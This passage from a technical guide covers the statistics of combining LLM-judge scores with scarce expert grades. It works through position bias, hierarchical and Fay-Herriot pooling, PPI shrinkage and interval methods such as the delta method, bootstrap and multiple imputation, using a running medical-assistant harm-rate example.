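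Position bias is easier to measure because the evaluator can change the order without changing either answer. Zhang and colleagues have the judge compare each pair in both orders. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Here θ is the preference between the answers and β is the position bias. Suppose that, ignoring ties, the judge chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, which gives a β of 0.45 and a θ of 0.25. Without the position bias, the judge would choose A about 62% of the time. Judges usually return a verdict without probabilities, so in practice estimating β takes many pairs.

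In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, two human raters and two judges, BayesJudge estimated β at 0.01 for the judge without position bias and 1.40 for the judge with it. When the judge saw each pair in only one order, the estimate of β remained clearly wrong. Raters should also be free to call a tie, because when they had to pick a winner, the model underestimated the probability of a tie by about 10 percentage points, even after all 1,000 comparisons.

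Zhang and colleagues then used SummEval, where three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the summaries, and added GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They hid one rater's grades at a time and predicted them from everyone else's. The table shows how often these predictions were right.

| Method | Predicting experts | Predicting crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| MACE | 38.0% | 69.1% |
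| BayesJudge, human grades only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| BayesJudge, judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| BayesJudge, both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

With only the human grades, every method predicted the crowdworkers' grades much better than the experts', because the five crowdworkers dominated the consensus over the three experts. Adding the judge, whose verdicts were closer to the experts', moved the latent grade towards the experts and away from the crowdworkers. No method predicted both groups well. The two groups seem to have judged the summaries by different standards, so the evaluator has to decide whose standard to target before pooling their grades.

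## Hierarchical models that share information across systems and tasks

So far the running example has had a single target, the harm rate over the whole stream of answers, but evaluators often need more detail. Suppose the 10,000 answers came from four medical assistants and covered five topics, and a health service wants to know how each assistant does on each topic. That makes 20 *cells*, each a combination of one system and one task. If the answers and the clinicians' 200 grades are spread evenly, each cell has 500 judge scores but only ten clinician grades.

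A *hierarchical model* estimates all the cells together. It assumes that quantities such as the harm rate or the judge's errors vary from cell to cell around a common average, and it estimates both the average and the amount of variation from the data. Below, the clinicians' grades again count as correct.

### Why ten grades are not enough

In a cell where 10% of the answers are harmful, ten grades give a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, and there is a 35% chance that they include no harmful answer. PPI with the weight of 0.44 from the running example reduces the standard error only to 7.9 points. Estimating the judge's sensitivity separately for each cell is unworkable, because an average cell has only one graded harmful answer.

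The opposite extreme is *complete pooling*, which assumes that the judge errs in the same way everywhere and uses all 200 grades to estimate one correction. Both extremes failed on Fiedler's biology questions, where Gemma 3's true accuracy was 77%. Using error rates from another model's answers gave a 95% interval of 0 to 44%, which excludes the true value, and using error rates from Gemma's own answers gave an uninformative interval of 0 to 100%.

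*Partial pooling* is a compromise between the two. Each cell's estimate is a weighted average of the cell's own data and the common average, with more weight on the cell's data when there are more of them.

### Partial pooling by hand

The simplest quantity to pool is the gap between the experts' scores and the judge's. In the running example, the clinicians' average was 7 points below the judge's, a gap of −0.07. Suppose the true gaps in the 20 cells vary around −0.07 with a standard deviation τ of 0.04.

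For one assistant's answers about medicines, the clinicians have graded 60 answers instead of ten. The judge raised ten false alarms on these and missed one harmful answer, so the cell's own gap is (1 − 10)/60 = −0.15. Its standard error s is about 0.05. Weighting each piece of evidence by the inverse of its variance gives

weight on the cell's own gap = τ²/(τ² + s²) = 0.04²/(0.04² + 0.05²) = 0.39

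pooled gap = 0.39 × (−0.15) + 0.61 × (−0.07) ≈ −0.10

standard deviation = √(τ²s²/(τ² + s²)) ≈ 0.03.

If the judge flags 22% of this cell's 500 other answers, the estimated harm rate is 12%. The estimate would have been 7% using only the cell's own gap and 15% using only the common gap.

With only ten grades, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.10 and the weight on the cell's own gap would be 13%, so the estimate would depend mostly on the other cells. The same observed gap of −0.15 would give a pooled gap of −0.08. With 240 grades, the weight would be about 70%.

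### The full model

A gap combines misses, false alarms and the harm rate in one number. A fuller model gives each cell c its own harm rate θ, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and draws each of them from a common distribution:

θ_c ~ Beta(κ₁φ₁, κ₁(1 − φ₁))

Se_c ~ Beta(κ₂φ₂, κ₂(1 − φ₂))

Sp_c ~ Beta(κ₃φ₃, κ₃(1 − φ₃)).

A beta distribution describes an unknown proportion. Here φ is the average over all cells, and κ sets how tightly the cells cluster around it. For each answer i in cell c, the model then says

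Yᵢ ~ Bernoulli(θ_c)

Fᵢ ~ Bernoulli(Se_c) if the answer is harmful, and Bernoulli(1 − Sp_c) if it is acceptable,

where Bernoulli(p) means a yes with probability p. For answers that clinicians have not graded, Y is unknown, and the judge flags them with probability Se_c × θ_c + (1 − Sp_c)(1 − θ_c). The six values of φ and κ need priors of their own. Software then draws samples from the posterior of all the unknowns at once.

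The value of κ works like a number of extra graded answers. If φ₃ is 0.90 and κ₃ is 50, every cell starts as if clinicians had already graded 50 acceptable answers there and the judge had passed 45 of them. If the judge passed all nine of a cell's acceptable answers in the calibration set, the estimated specificity for that cell would be (45 + 9)/(50 + 9), or 91.5%, rather than 100%. A κ₃ of 50 corresponds to a spread between cells of about 4 percentage points.

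*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) used almost the same equations to combine judgments from 762 crowd workers on whether documents were relevant to 100 search topics. The model is Dawid-Skene with shared distributions added, and it gives each topic its own share of relevant documents and each worker a sensitivity and a specificity. The workers supplied about 90,000 labels for 19,033 topic-document pairs. Official assessors had judged 2,275 of these pairs, and their judgments anchored the model. The estimated specificities varied widely between workers. Several of the most prolific workers were no better than chance, and the top two had given the same answer every time. These workers' labels hardly affected the results because their J was close to zero.

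In the evaluator's version, the results depend heavily on how much the judge's specificity varies between cells. Suppose the judge flags 17% of answers overall but 25% in one cell. If its error rates are the same everywhere, the harm rate in that cell is (0.25 − 0.10)/0.70, or 21%. But if the harm rate there is 10%, the same as overall, a specificity of 0.81 would explain the flags equally well. Ten clinician grades are too few to distinguish these explanations, since we would expect about two harmful answers under the first and one under the second. The model divides the excess flags between harm and false alarms according to the spread it assigns to specificity across cells.

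A model can also share information along a continuous score, rather than between separate cells. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes Theodon, a model developed at Meta to measure how much content breaks the platform's rules. Violations often make up less than 0.1% of content, so Meta uses a classifier to pick likely violations for human review. In Theodon, the violation rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity change smoothly with the classifier's score. A reviewer's mistakes on content that scored 0.50 therefore provide evidence about their accuracy on content that scored 0.55, but very little about their accuracy on content that scored 0.95. When predicting true labels on public datasets, Theodon scored 1 to 4% higher than the best alternatives on a standard measure of how well a method finds rare positives.

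Two of the same researchers later helped develop Maven, which combines scarce expert labels with plentiful crowd labels to measure how well an AI model performs on yes-or-no tasks. In *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*, Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) describe it as a hierarchical Bayesian model that uses the ranking of the AI model's scores rather than their exact values. It can therefore handle models whose scores are distributed very differently, and its running time does not grow with the dataset. On simulated and real data, they report less bias than with crowd labels alone and less variance than with expert labels alone. Meta uses Maven to measure models in production.

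According to an earlier abstract of the paper, Maven also fills in the missing expert labels, so an evaluator can compute many performance measures from one fit. The same abstract reports that, for one production model, Maven matched the variance of the expert-only estimate at 42% lower labelling cost, a figure the published abstract omits. The saving depends on the relative price of expert and crowd labels as well as on the method, so it may not carry over to other settings.

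### Predicting the judge or predicting the expert

The model above describes the judge's score given the expert grade. Other models describe the expert grade given the judge's score, as the chain rule estimate does when it uses the harm rates among flagged and unflagged answers. For a single cell, either description can be converted into the other if the harm rate is known. The choice matters in a hierarchical model because it determines which quantities the model treats as similar across cells.

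Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in every cell. In a cell where 5% of the answers are harmful, 30% of the flagged answers are harmful. In a cell where 20% are harmful, 67% of the flagged answers are. A model that pools these percentages pulls them toward each other even though they really differ. Pooling sensitivity and specificity avoids this, because they are the same in both cells. But predicting the expert grade directly gives an estimate for each ungraded answer, and it still works when the evaluator has chosen answers for grading by their judge score.

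Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, predicts the reference grade on a scale from 1 to 5. For each rubric r,

grade ~ Normal(α_r + β_r × judge's score, σ_r²).

α_r corrects for a judge that is too strict or too lenient, and β_r corrects for one that compresses or exaggerates differences between answers. Both come from distributions shared by all rubrics, so the estimates for a new rubric with only five graded answers can also use data from the other rubrics.

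Morandi's experiments use only one rubric, so they do not test that sharing. In place of human grades, they use the average of four GPT-4 ratings for each of 1,700 answers, and the "judge" is a formula that distorts this average and adds noise. Before correction, the judge's scores were off by 0.74 points on average. The straight-line correction reduced this error to 0.356 with 100 graded answers and did no better with 1,500 (0.359). A neural network, which can follow a curve, reduced it to 0.340 with 100 and 0.320 with 1,500.

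A straight-line fit improves little after 100 answers, and that finding should hold elsewhere. But the network's advantage with more data comes partly from the experiment's design, because Morandi gave the artificial judge a curved distortion that no straight line can fit. The network's results also come from a single random draw of the data. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), which cites this work, still lists joint calibration across different tasks or rubrics as an open problem.

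### A version that needs only averages

Government statisticians have long had the same problem with surveys. A national survey may include only a few people from each county, and none from some. *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of this field, explains that estimates for such areas have to borrow information from related areas. The standard method is a model that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979. For an AI evaluation, it needs just three numbers from each cell: the experts' average, its standard error and the judge's average. The model has two parts:

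experts' average = θ_c + sampling error, with variance s_c²

θ_c = β₀ + β₁ × judge's average + u_c, with u_c ~ Normal(0, τ²).

The last line is a regression across cells that predicts each cell's harm rate from its judge scores. The term u_c allows the true rate to differ from the prediction. The final estimate is again a weighted average, with weight τ²/(τ² + s_c²) on the experts' average and the rest on the prediction.

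Suppose the judge flags 25% of the answers in a cell, the regression predicts a harm rate of 18%, and the clinicians found 3 harmful answers among the 10 they graded. If τ is 0.04 and the standard error is the typical 9.5 points, the clinicians' average gets a weight of 15%, and the estimate is about 20%. Its standard deviation is 3.7 points, treating τ and the regression line as known.

The worked example with gaps subtracted a constant from the judge's average, which is equivalent to setting the slope β₁ to 1. Fay and Herriot's model estimates this slope instead. If cells differ mainly in how much harm they contain, the slope should be about 1/0.70, or 1.4, for a judge with a J of 0.70, as in the Rogan-Gladen correction. If flag rates differ mainly because the judge is stricter in some cells than in others, the slope will be near zero, and the judge's scores will have little influence on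 the estimates.

When grades are few, the model can make the assistants look safer than they are. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that analysts normally treat the sampling variances as known. With yes-or-no grades, analysts would have to estimate these variances from the grades themselves. A cell with no harmful answers in ten then has an estimated variance of zero, so its experts' average gets full weight and the estimated harm rate is exactly 0%. A cell with three harmful answers in ten has a large estimated variance, so its average gets a weight of only 7%. As a result, the estimates for unlucky cells are pulled down, while those for cells that had no harmful answers by luck stay at 0%. The evaluator can avoid this by computing every cell's variance from the overall harm rate or from the rate that the regression predicts.

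The model also assumes that the averages are normally distributed. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that analysts have often applied the model successfully to yes-or-no outcomes despite this assumption. But with ten grades per cell and a 10% harm rate, the normal approximation is poor, and the full model, which works with counts, is safer.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) applies this approach to AI evaluation. It combines the direct average for each subgroup of the test data with a regression prediction, and finds that the combination consistently estimates a model's performance more precisely than either does alone.

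### Shrinking PPI estimates

The experts' average in these formulas can be replaced by a PPI estimate, which is usually more precise. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, compute a PPI estimate with its own best λ for each cell and then pull it towards the judge's average in the same cell:

estimate = w_c × PPI estimate + (1 − w_c) × judge's average, with w_c = ω/(ω + variance of the PPI estimate).

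A single number ω controls the pull in all cells. Since the true values are unknown, Li and Ignatiadis derive an unbiased estimate of the average squared error for any ω, and choose the ω that minimizes this estimate. They prove that, as the number of cells grows, the average squared error becomes no larger than that of the PPI estimates or the judge's averages, whichever is lower. The proof treats the variances and correlations within each cell as known, but in practice they have to be estimated.

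The method was tested on groups of Amazon reviews. The ratings of 20% of the reviews were available as labels, and a language model predicted the rest. The table shows the average squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Basic model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Model's average alone | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| PPI with tuned λ | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| The same, pulled towards the mean of all groups | 9.3 | 6.3 |
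| The same, pulled towards the model's average in each group | 8.5 | 3.3 |

The fine-tuned model's predictions were so accurate that using them directly gave a lower error than PPI, which removes their bias but adds variance. Shrinking the PPI estimates towards the predictions halved PPI's error. With the basic model, most of the improvement came from PPI itself, and shrinking towards the common mean worked almost as well as shrinking towards the model's averages.

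The method pulls estimates towards the judge's raw average, so it gains less when the judge is wrong in the same direction everywhere. In the running example, with ten grades per cell, PPI alone has a typical error of 7.9 points. According to a formula in the paper, pulling towards the judge's raw average would reduce this to about 5.7 points. Subtracting the common 7 points from the judge's averages first would reduce it to about 3.6. Fay and Herriot's regression does this subtraction automatically. Li and Ignatiadis leave intervals to future work, so their method currently gives estimates without a measure of uncertainty.

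### Systems, tasks and graders in one regression

The 20 cells are not simply a list. Five of them belong to each assistant and four to each topic, and the judge may be too lenient with one assistant on every topic. A regression can represent this structure by adding up separate effects:

gap = overall average + effect of the assistant + effect of the topic + effect of the combination.

Each kind of effect has its own common distribution and its own spread.

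The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, developed *HiBayES*, a framework with free software for fitting such models to AI evaluations. The institute points out that evaluation data usually have several levels, with repeated attempts at each question, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. Ignoring these levels can make results look far too precise. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each, always solves five of them and never solves the others. If the 100 attempts are treated as independent, the agent's 50% success rate has a standard error of 5 points. But repeating a task adds no information here, so there are only ten independent observations, and the standard error is 16 points.

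The institute demonstrates HiBayES on one model across several benchmarks of different sizes, on a comparison of two models, and on four models attempting GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. In the two-model comparison, HiBayES found much the same differences as ordinary significance tests. On GAIA, where the models always solved some tasks and never solved others, a statistical model that let success rates vary between tasks fitted the data better than one that did not. HiBayES takes the scores as given, so these examples pool information about the performance of AI systems but not about a judge's errors.

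*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, also models the graders. Like Bridge, it models a score from 1 to 10 with cutoffs on a hidden scale. The position on that scale is the sum of an effect for the grader, an effect for the AI system and, where needed, an effect for their combination. The effects of human graders come from one common distribution and those of automated judges from another. The estimated effect of a judge with few scores is therefore pulled towards the average for judges rather than the average for humans, and the difference between the two averages shows whether judges as a group are stricter than humans.

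The combined effect of grader and system shows whether a judge favours particular systems, perhaps those from its own developer. In one example, each of two judges seems to favour the model from its own family, but the intervals overlap and Dubois and colleagues say more data would be needed. In another, graders appear to disagree badly, but agreement rises substantially once the statistical model removes each grader's constant severity. All the examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but provide no evidence about real judges. Dubois and colleagues also estimate the effect of each combination of grader and system separately. With only ten grades per combination, an evaluator would do better to model these effects as draws from a common distribution too.

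### A system that nobody has graded

Now suppose there is a fifth assistant whose answers clinicians have not graded. The judge flags 20% of its 500 answers on one topic. The best guess at the gap is the common mean of −0.07, which gives a harm rate of 13%.

The uncertainty has three parts. The new cell's gap may differ from the mean, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The mean, estimated from 200 grades, has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The flag rate adds 1.8 points. These combine to a standard deviation of 5 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 23%. Grading more answers from the four old assistants would reduce only the 2.5 points, so the standard deviation would stay above 4 points until clinicians graded the new assistant itself.

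The shared effects in the regression matter when the evaluator wants the new assistant's average over all five topics. If the gaps in its five cells varied independently, their differences from the common mean would partly cancel, leaving the average with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If half of the variance comes from an effect that all five cells share, the standard deviation is 3.1 points. A model that omits the shared effect will therefore understate the uncertainty for the systems that have no grades.

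All of this assumes that the new assistant is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that before seeing its data the evaluator has no reason to expect the judge to treat it differently. This may be reasonable for a routine update but is unreasonable for an assistant whose developers trained it against the judge. Even without such training, the differences between systems can be large. The two judges in Afrasyab's study of clinical models disagreed by 54 points about one system and by under 5 about another, so a spread of 4 points between systems may be optimistic.

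### When a dangerous cell looks like an outlier

The main objection to partial pooling is that it can hide the cells that matter most. Suppose one assistant's answers about medicines are confident and well written, but a quarter of them are harmful and the judge flags only 10% of all the answers. The clinicians grade ten answers and find three harmful. The judge flagged only one of the ten, which was among those three, so the observed gap between the clinicians' rate and the judge's is +0.20.

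With a common mean of −0.07, a spread of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.10, the pooled gap is −0.03. The estimated harm rate is about 7%, and its 95% interval reaches only to about 14%, although clinicians found harm in 30% of the answers they read and the true rate is 25%. The model assumes that gaps follow a normal distribution, under which this cell's true gap of +0.15 would be more than five standard deviations from the mean, so it attributes nearly all of the discrepancy to chance. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) notes that in common models of this kind a single variance controls how strongly every area is pooled. In the example, the 19 well-behaved cells largely determine how far the dangerous cell's estimate is pulled toward the common mean.

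Defenders of pooling can answer that luck often is the explanation. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) explains that when analysts estimate many quantities at once, some come out large by chance, so the most extreme estimates tend to be exaggerated. Even if all 20 cells were ordinary, the chance that at least one would show a gap as high as +0.20 would be roughly one in seven. An evaluator who trusted unpooled estimates would often raise alarms about whichever assistant had the worst luck.

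But the mathematical case for pooling is about the average error over all cells, so the estimate for a particular cell may not improve. In the Amazon experiment with the basic model, the estimates of Li and Ignatiadis were closer to the truth than the labels alone in 71% of the groups. For a regulator, underestimating harm in the worst cell may matter more than small improvements in the rest.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, such as Student's t, which allows for occasional cells far from the mean. The table shows the estimated harm rate for the dangerous cell under each assumption. It also shows what the estimates would be if clinicians had graded 60 answers and found the same gap, with a standard error of 0.05.

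| Method | 10 grades | 60 grades |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling (judge's rate plus the cell's own gap) | 30% | 30% |
| Pooling with a normal distribution | 7% | 14% |
| Pooling with a t distribution (3 degrees of freedom, scale 0.04) | 11% | 26% |

With 60 grades, the heavy-tailed model mostly stops pulling this cell's estimate toward the others. With ten, the estimate is still far too low, but its interval now extends to about 32%, which includes the true value. The heavy tails have little effect in ordinary cells. For the cell worked out by hand earlier, the pooled gap would change from −0.10 to −0.11. Li and Ignatiadis mention that Cortinovis and Caron combined PPI with a heavy-tailed prior in 2025, though for one estimate at a time.

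Another remedy is to add predictors of the gap to the regression. If the judge tends to overlook wrong doses, including the share of answers that mention a dose will pull the dangerous cell towards other cells with many doses. This works only for anticipated weaknesses, and an entirely new kind of failure has no similar cells to be pulled towards. With 20 cells, the regression can also support only one or two predictors.

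The evaluator can also publish the unpooled estimates beside the pooled ones. A reader would then see that the clinicians found harm in three of ten answers, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 65%, next to a pooled estimate of 7%. The conflict is a good reason to grade more answers in that cell, but until then the reader still won't know which estimate to believe.

None of these remedies helps when the danger doesn't show up in the sample. If a quarter of the answers in a cell are harmful, there is a 24% chance that a sample of ten includes at most one harmful answer. The cell then looks ordinary with or without pooling.

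### When there are few cells

The calculations above treated the spread of 0.04 as known. In practice it must be estimated from the same sparse data, and the results depend heavily on it. The table repeats the hand calculation for three values of the spread, keeping the cell's own gap at −0.15 and its standard error at 0.05.

| Spread between cells | Weight on the cell's own gap | Pooled gap | Standard deviation | Standard deviation for a cell with no grades |
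|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 39% | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 80% | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Twenty cells with ten grades each can hardly distinguish between these rows. If the true spread is 0.04, the observed gaps will have a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.10 from sampling noise alone. In roughly 38% of repetitions, the observed gaps would vary less than noise alone predicts, so the usual estimate of the spread would be zero and the model would treat all the cells as identical. Observed gaps with a standard deviation of 0.11 are also compatible with a true spread of about 0.12.

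A method that treats one estimate of the spread as exact can therefore give intervals that are much too narrow. Carpenter warns that maximum likelihood can fail completely in hierarchical models, because the likelihood may grow without limit as the spread approaches zero. A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on the spread and averages over all plausible values. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* reports that this generally gives better-calibrated intervals than plugging in a single estimate.

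The prior on the spread then matters, because one that is harmless in a large dataset may dominate a small one. Carpenter describes his prior on κ as weakly informative. If κ starts at 1, the prior puts less than 0.3% of its probability on values above 50, which amounts to assuming that graders differ a great deal. Data from 762 workers could easily outweigh this assumption, but data from four assistants could not, so the model would pool very little.

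A separate Bayesian model for each cell also needs priors, and sparse data give those priors even more influence. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) compared separate and hierarchical models of people who label species. When each person had labelled little, the hierarchical models had better coverage and smaller errors, and were less sensitive to the choice of prior. With the sparsest data, a simple hierarchical model also performed better than a more complex one that allowed for species occurring together.

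More cells help more than anything else. In simulations of Fay and Herriot's model, *Fully Bayesian Spectral Clustering and Benchmarking with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the model's estimates of its own error became more precise as the number of areas grew. The benefit depends on the number of units at the relevant level, which for a new assistant means the four existing assistants rather than their 20 cells. Even if clinicians graded every answer and the judge's gap for each of the four were known exactly, the 95% interval for the true spread between assistants would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the observed spread. An evaluator with so few assistants can fit the model with several priors on the spread and report how much the estimates change. If the verdict on an assistant changes with the prior, that assistant needs its own clinician grades.

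## Carrying every source of uncertainty into the final interval

A hierarchical model produces intervals that are too narrow if it treats its estimated spread between cells as exact. An evaluator can make the same mistake at every other step of a combined evaluation. An interval reflects only the uncertainty included in its calculation, so the evaluator has to identify what could have turned out differently and check which of those things the formula includes.

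### What could have turned out differently

The table lists what might change if someone repeated the running example from the start, and whether the usual intervals allow for it.

| Source of uncertainty | What would change | Interval from the judge's average alone | PPI++ interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of outputs | The 10,000 scored answers | Included | Included |
| Few expert grades | The 200 graded answers | Omitted | Included |
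| Several answers per prompt | The prompts | Omitted | Omitted |
| Randomness in the assistant | Its answer to the same question | Included if the questions are a fresh sample | Included if the questions are a fresh sample |
| Randomness in the judge | Its verdict on the same answer | Included | Included |
| Choice of judge and its instructions | The judge's bias | Omitted | Bias removed by the correction |
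| Expert disagreement | The clinicians on the panel | Omitted | Omitted |
| Choice of statistical model | The formula | Omitted | Omitted |

Benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks often misstate the uncertainty from sampling. Some report only how much a system's score varied between runs on the same tasks, and ignore how much it would vary with different tasks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. After he allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common reporting practices conflate different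 notions of performance. A system's score on all tasks of a given kind is a different quantity from its score on the benchmark's particular tasks, and is more uncertain.

The judge's own randomness can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in a judge's scores for single answers came from repeating the same call. PPI++ needs no extra term for this randomness, because noisier verdicts correlate less with the clinicians' grades, which widens the interval. Averaging several runs would narrow the interval, provided the evaluator averages runs in the same way for the calibration set and the pool.

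The choice of judge matters most when nobody corrects the scores. Messing had three judges rate 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench at its default settings. Scoring more outputs does not reduce this source of variance. In Messing's simulation with Chatbot Arena data, 95% intervals from one judge and one set of instructions had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

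The "true" value in that simulation was the average of three judges under five sets of instructions, so the 78% does not measure agreement with people. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.) Expert grades largely remove the problem, because PPI++ corrects the bias of whichever judge the evaluator uses. That protection fails if the evaluator tries several judges and reports the corrected estimate that looks best.

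Nothing in PPI++ allows for the choice of experts. Lee and colleagues state openly that they assume human disagreement is absent or already resolved. Suppose four clinicians each graded 50 of the 200 answers, and that clinicians differ in severity enough for their harm rates on the same answers to vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average severity of four clinicians then has a standard error of 3/√4, or 1.5 points. Adding this to the 1.8 points of PPI++ gives

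√(1.8² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.3 points.

Adding clinicians would reduce the 1.5 points, but grading more answers would not. This term belongs in the interval only if the target is the judgement of clinicians in general. If the target is the verdict of these four, their severity is part of the quantity being estimated.

The choice of formula is harder to express as a standard error. The same 200 grades and 10,000 scores have given estimates of 10.0%, 10.4%, 11.0% and 11.4%, depending on the method. An evaluator can report the alternative estimates beside the main result. Fiedler recommends stating which kinds of randomness an interval represents, since a reader can't tell from its width.

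### The cost of treating error rates as known

The most damaging omission is often the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose an evaluator measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set, puts them into the Rogan-Gladen correction, which converts the flag rate into a harm rate, and from then on treats them as exact. Only the sampling of the 10,000 flags is left, and the standard error is

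√(0.18 × 0.82/10,000)/0.70 ≈ 0.55 points.

The full calculation gave about 3.2 points, so the apparent gain in precision, almost sixfold, is false. The interval shrinks from 5.1–17.8% to 10.4–12.5%, and over repeated studies intervals this narrow would contain the true harm rate only about a quarter of the time. Statisticians call this *plug-in error*. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object to the same habit in antibody surveys, where analysts often apply the correction as if they knew the test's accuracy with certainty, "which is never the case".

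Plug-in error does the most harm when the condition is rare. An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, early in the COVID-19 pandemic estimated that 1.2% of people had been infected, with an interval of 0.7 to 1.8%. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* describes two reanalyses, which gave ranges of 0.27 to 3.21% and 0 to 2.1%. The second estimated the test's specificity at between 98.8 and 99.8%. At the lower end, 1.2% of uninfected people would test positive, so false positives alone could explain the survey's result.

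### Delta method, bootstrap and joint posterior

The *delta method* treats the correction formula as a straight line near the estimate. For each input, the analyst calculates how far the final estimate moves when that input moves by one point, and multiplies this by the input's standard error. The analyst then adds up the squares of these products. For the Rogan-Gladen estimate, the rates of change are 1/J for the flag rate, (1 − θ̂)/J for the specificity and −θ̂/J for the sensitivity.

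| Ingredient | Estimate | Standard error | Change in θ̂ per point | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18% | 0.38 points | 1.43 | 0.55 points |
| Specificity | 90% | 2.24 points | 1.27 | 2.83 points |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 8.94 points | −0.16 | 1.46 points |

The total is √(0.55² + 2.83² + 1.46²), or 3.2 points. The squares add because each term comes from a separate group of answers. The plug-in calculation includes only the first row.

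The delta method is quick and shows where the uncertainty comes from. It works less well when J is small, because the formula then curves sharply, and it fails when the calibration set contains no errors of one kind. In *Detection of neutralising antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 to determine population exposure*, none of 100 blood samples from before the pandemic tested positive, so the method would put the standard error of the test's specificity at zero. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each calibration count before computing the interval.

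The *bootstrap* replaces the calculus with repetition. For the running example it has four steps:

1. Draw 200 answers from the calibration set with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep each answer's expert grade and judge score together.
2. Separately draw 10,000 scores from the pool, again with replacement.
3. Recompute everything from these draws, including the error rates or the PPI weight λ, and record the estimate.
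4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the estimates.

Recomputing everything in the third step is essential because holding the error rates fixed would bring back the plug-in error. Fiedler uses this procedure throughout because it works for differences and percentage changes without requiring a new variance formula for each.

When two systems answer the same questions, each bootstrap draw must keep both answers to a question paired. Suppose each system gives harmful answers to 10% of 200 questions, and whether one system's answer is harmful has a correlation of 0.4 with whether the other's is. The standard error of the difference is 2.3 points if the bootstrap keeps the pairs. Resampling the systems separately would give 3.0 points, because it loses the correlation that arises when some questions tend to draw harmful answers from both.

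The bootstrap can only resample answers already in the calibration set. The judge missed four harmful answers in that set, and about 2% of bootstrap draws include none of the four, which makes the judge's estimated sensitivity 100% in those draws. If the clinicians had found no misses, no draw would contain one, and the interval would not account for the possibility that the judge misses harmful answers elsewhere.

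A *joint posterior* is a single probability distribution over the harm rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. To compute it, the analyst writes down the probability of the four counts in the calibration table and of the 1,800 flags in the pool, adds priors, and has software draw thousands of combinations of the three unknowns. Each draw has its own sensitivity and specificity, so the spread of the harm rate across the draws includes the uncertainty in both. The Scottish antibody study used such a model. Despite the 100 clean samples, its credible interval for the specificity extended down to 98.1%, and its estimates of how many donors had been infected included that uncertainty.

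The draws also give an interval for any quantity computed from them. Dubois and colleagues simulate scores from their fitted model to get intervals for agreement between graders.

In the running example, the joint posterior has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 from the delta method above. It is smaller because the joint posterior also uses the clinicians' finding that 20 of 200 answers were harmful, which the Rogan-Gladen formula leaves out. The difference does not come from better propagation of uncertainty, since the delta method also gives 1.8 points when applied to PPI++.

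### Filling in the missing grades

We can also treat the 10,000 ungraded answers as a dataset with a missing column. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) describes PPI in these terms, as the average of the observed grades minus a correction whose true value is zero. *Multiple imputation*, a standard statistical tool for missing data, fills in the missing values several times, each time with different plausible values.

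For each filled-in dataset, the analyst first draws a harm rate for flagged answers and one for unflagged answers from their posteriors. In the calibration set these rates were 16 in 34 and 4 in 166. The analyst then gives each ungraded answer a random grade with the matching probability, and computes the average and its variance as if clinicians had supplied every grade. After M rounds, *Rubin's rules*, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, combine the results:

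estimate = average of the M estimates

total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) × B,

where W is the average of the M variances and B is the variance of the M estimates around their mean.

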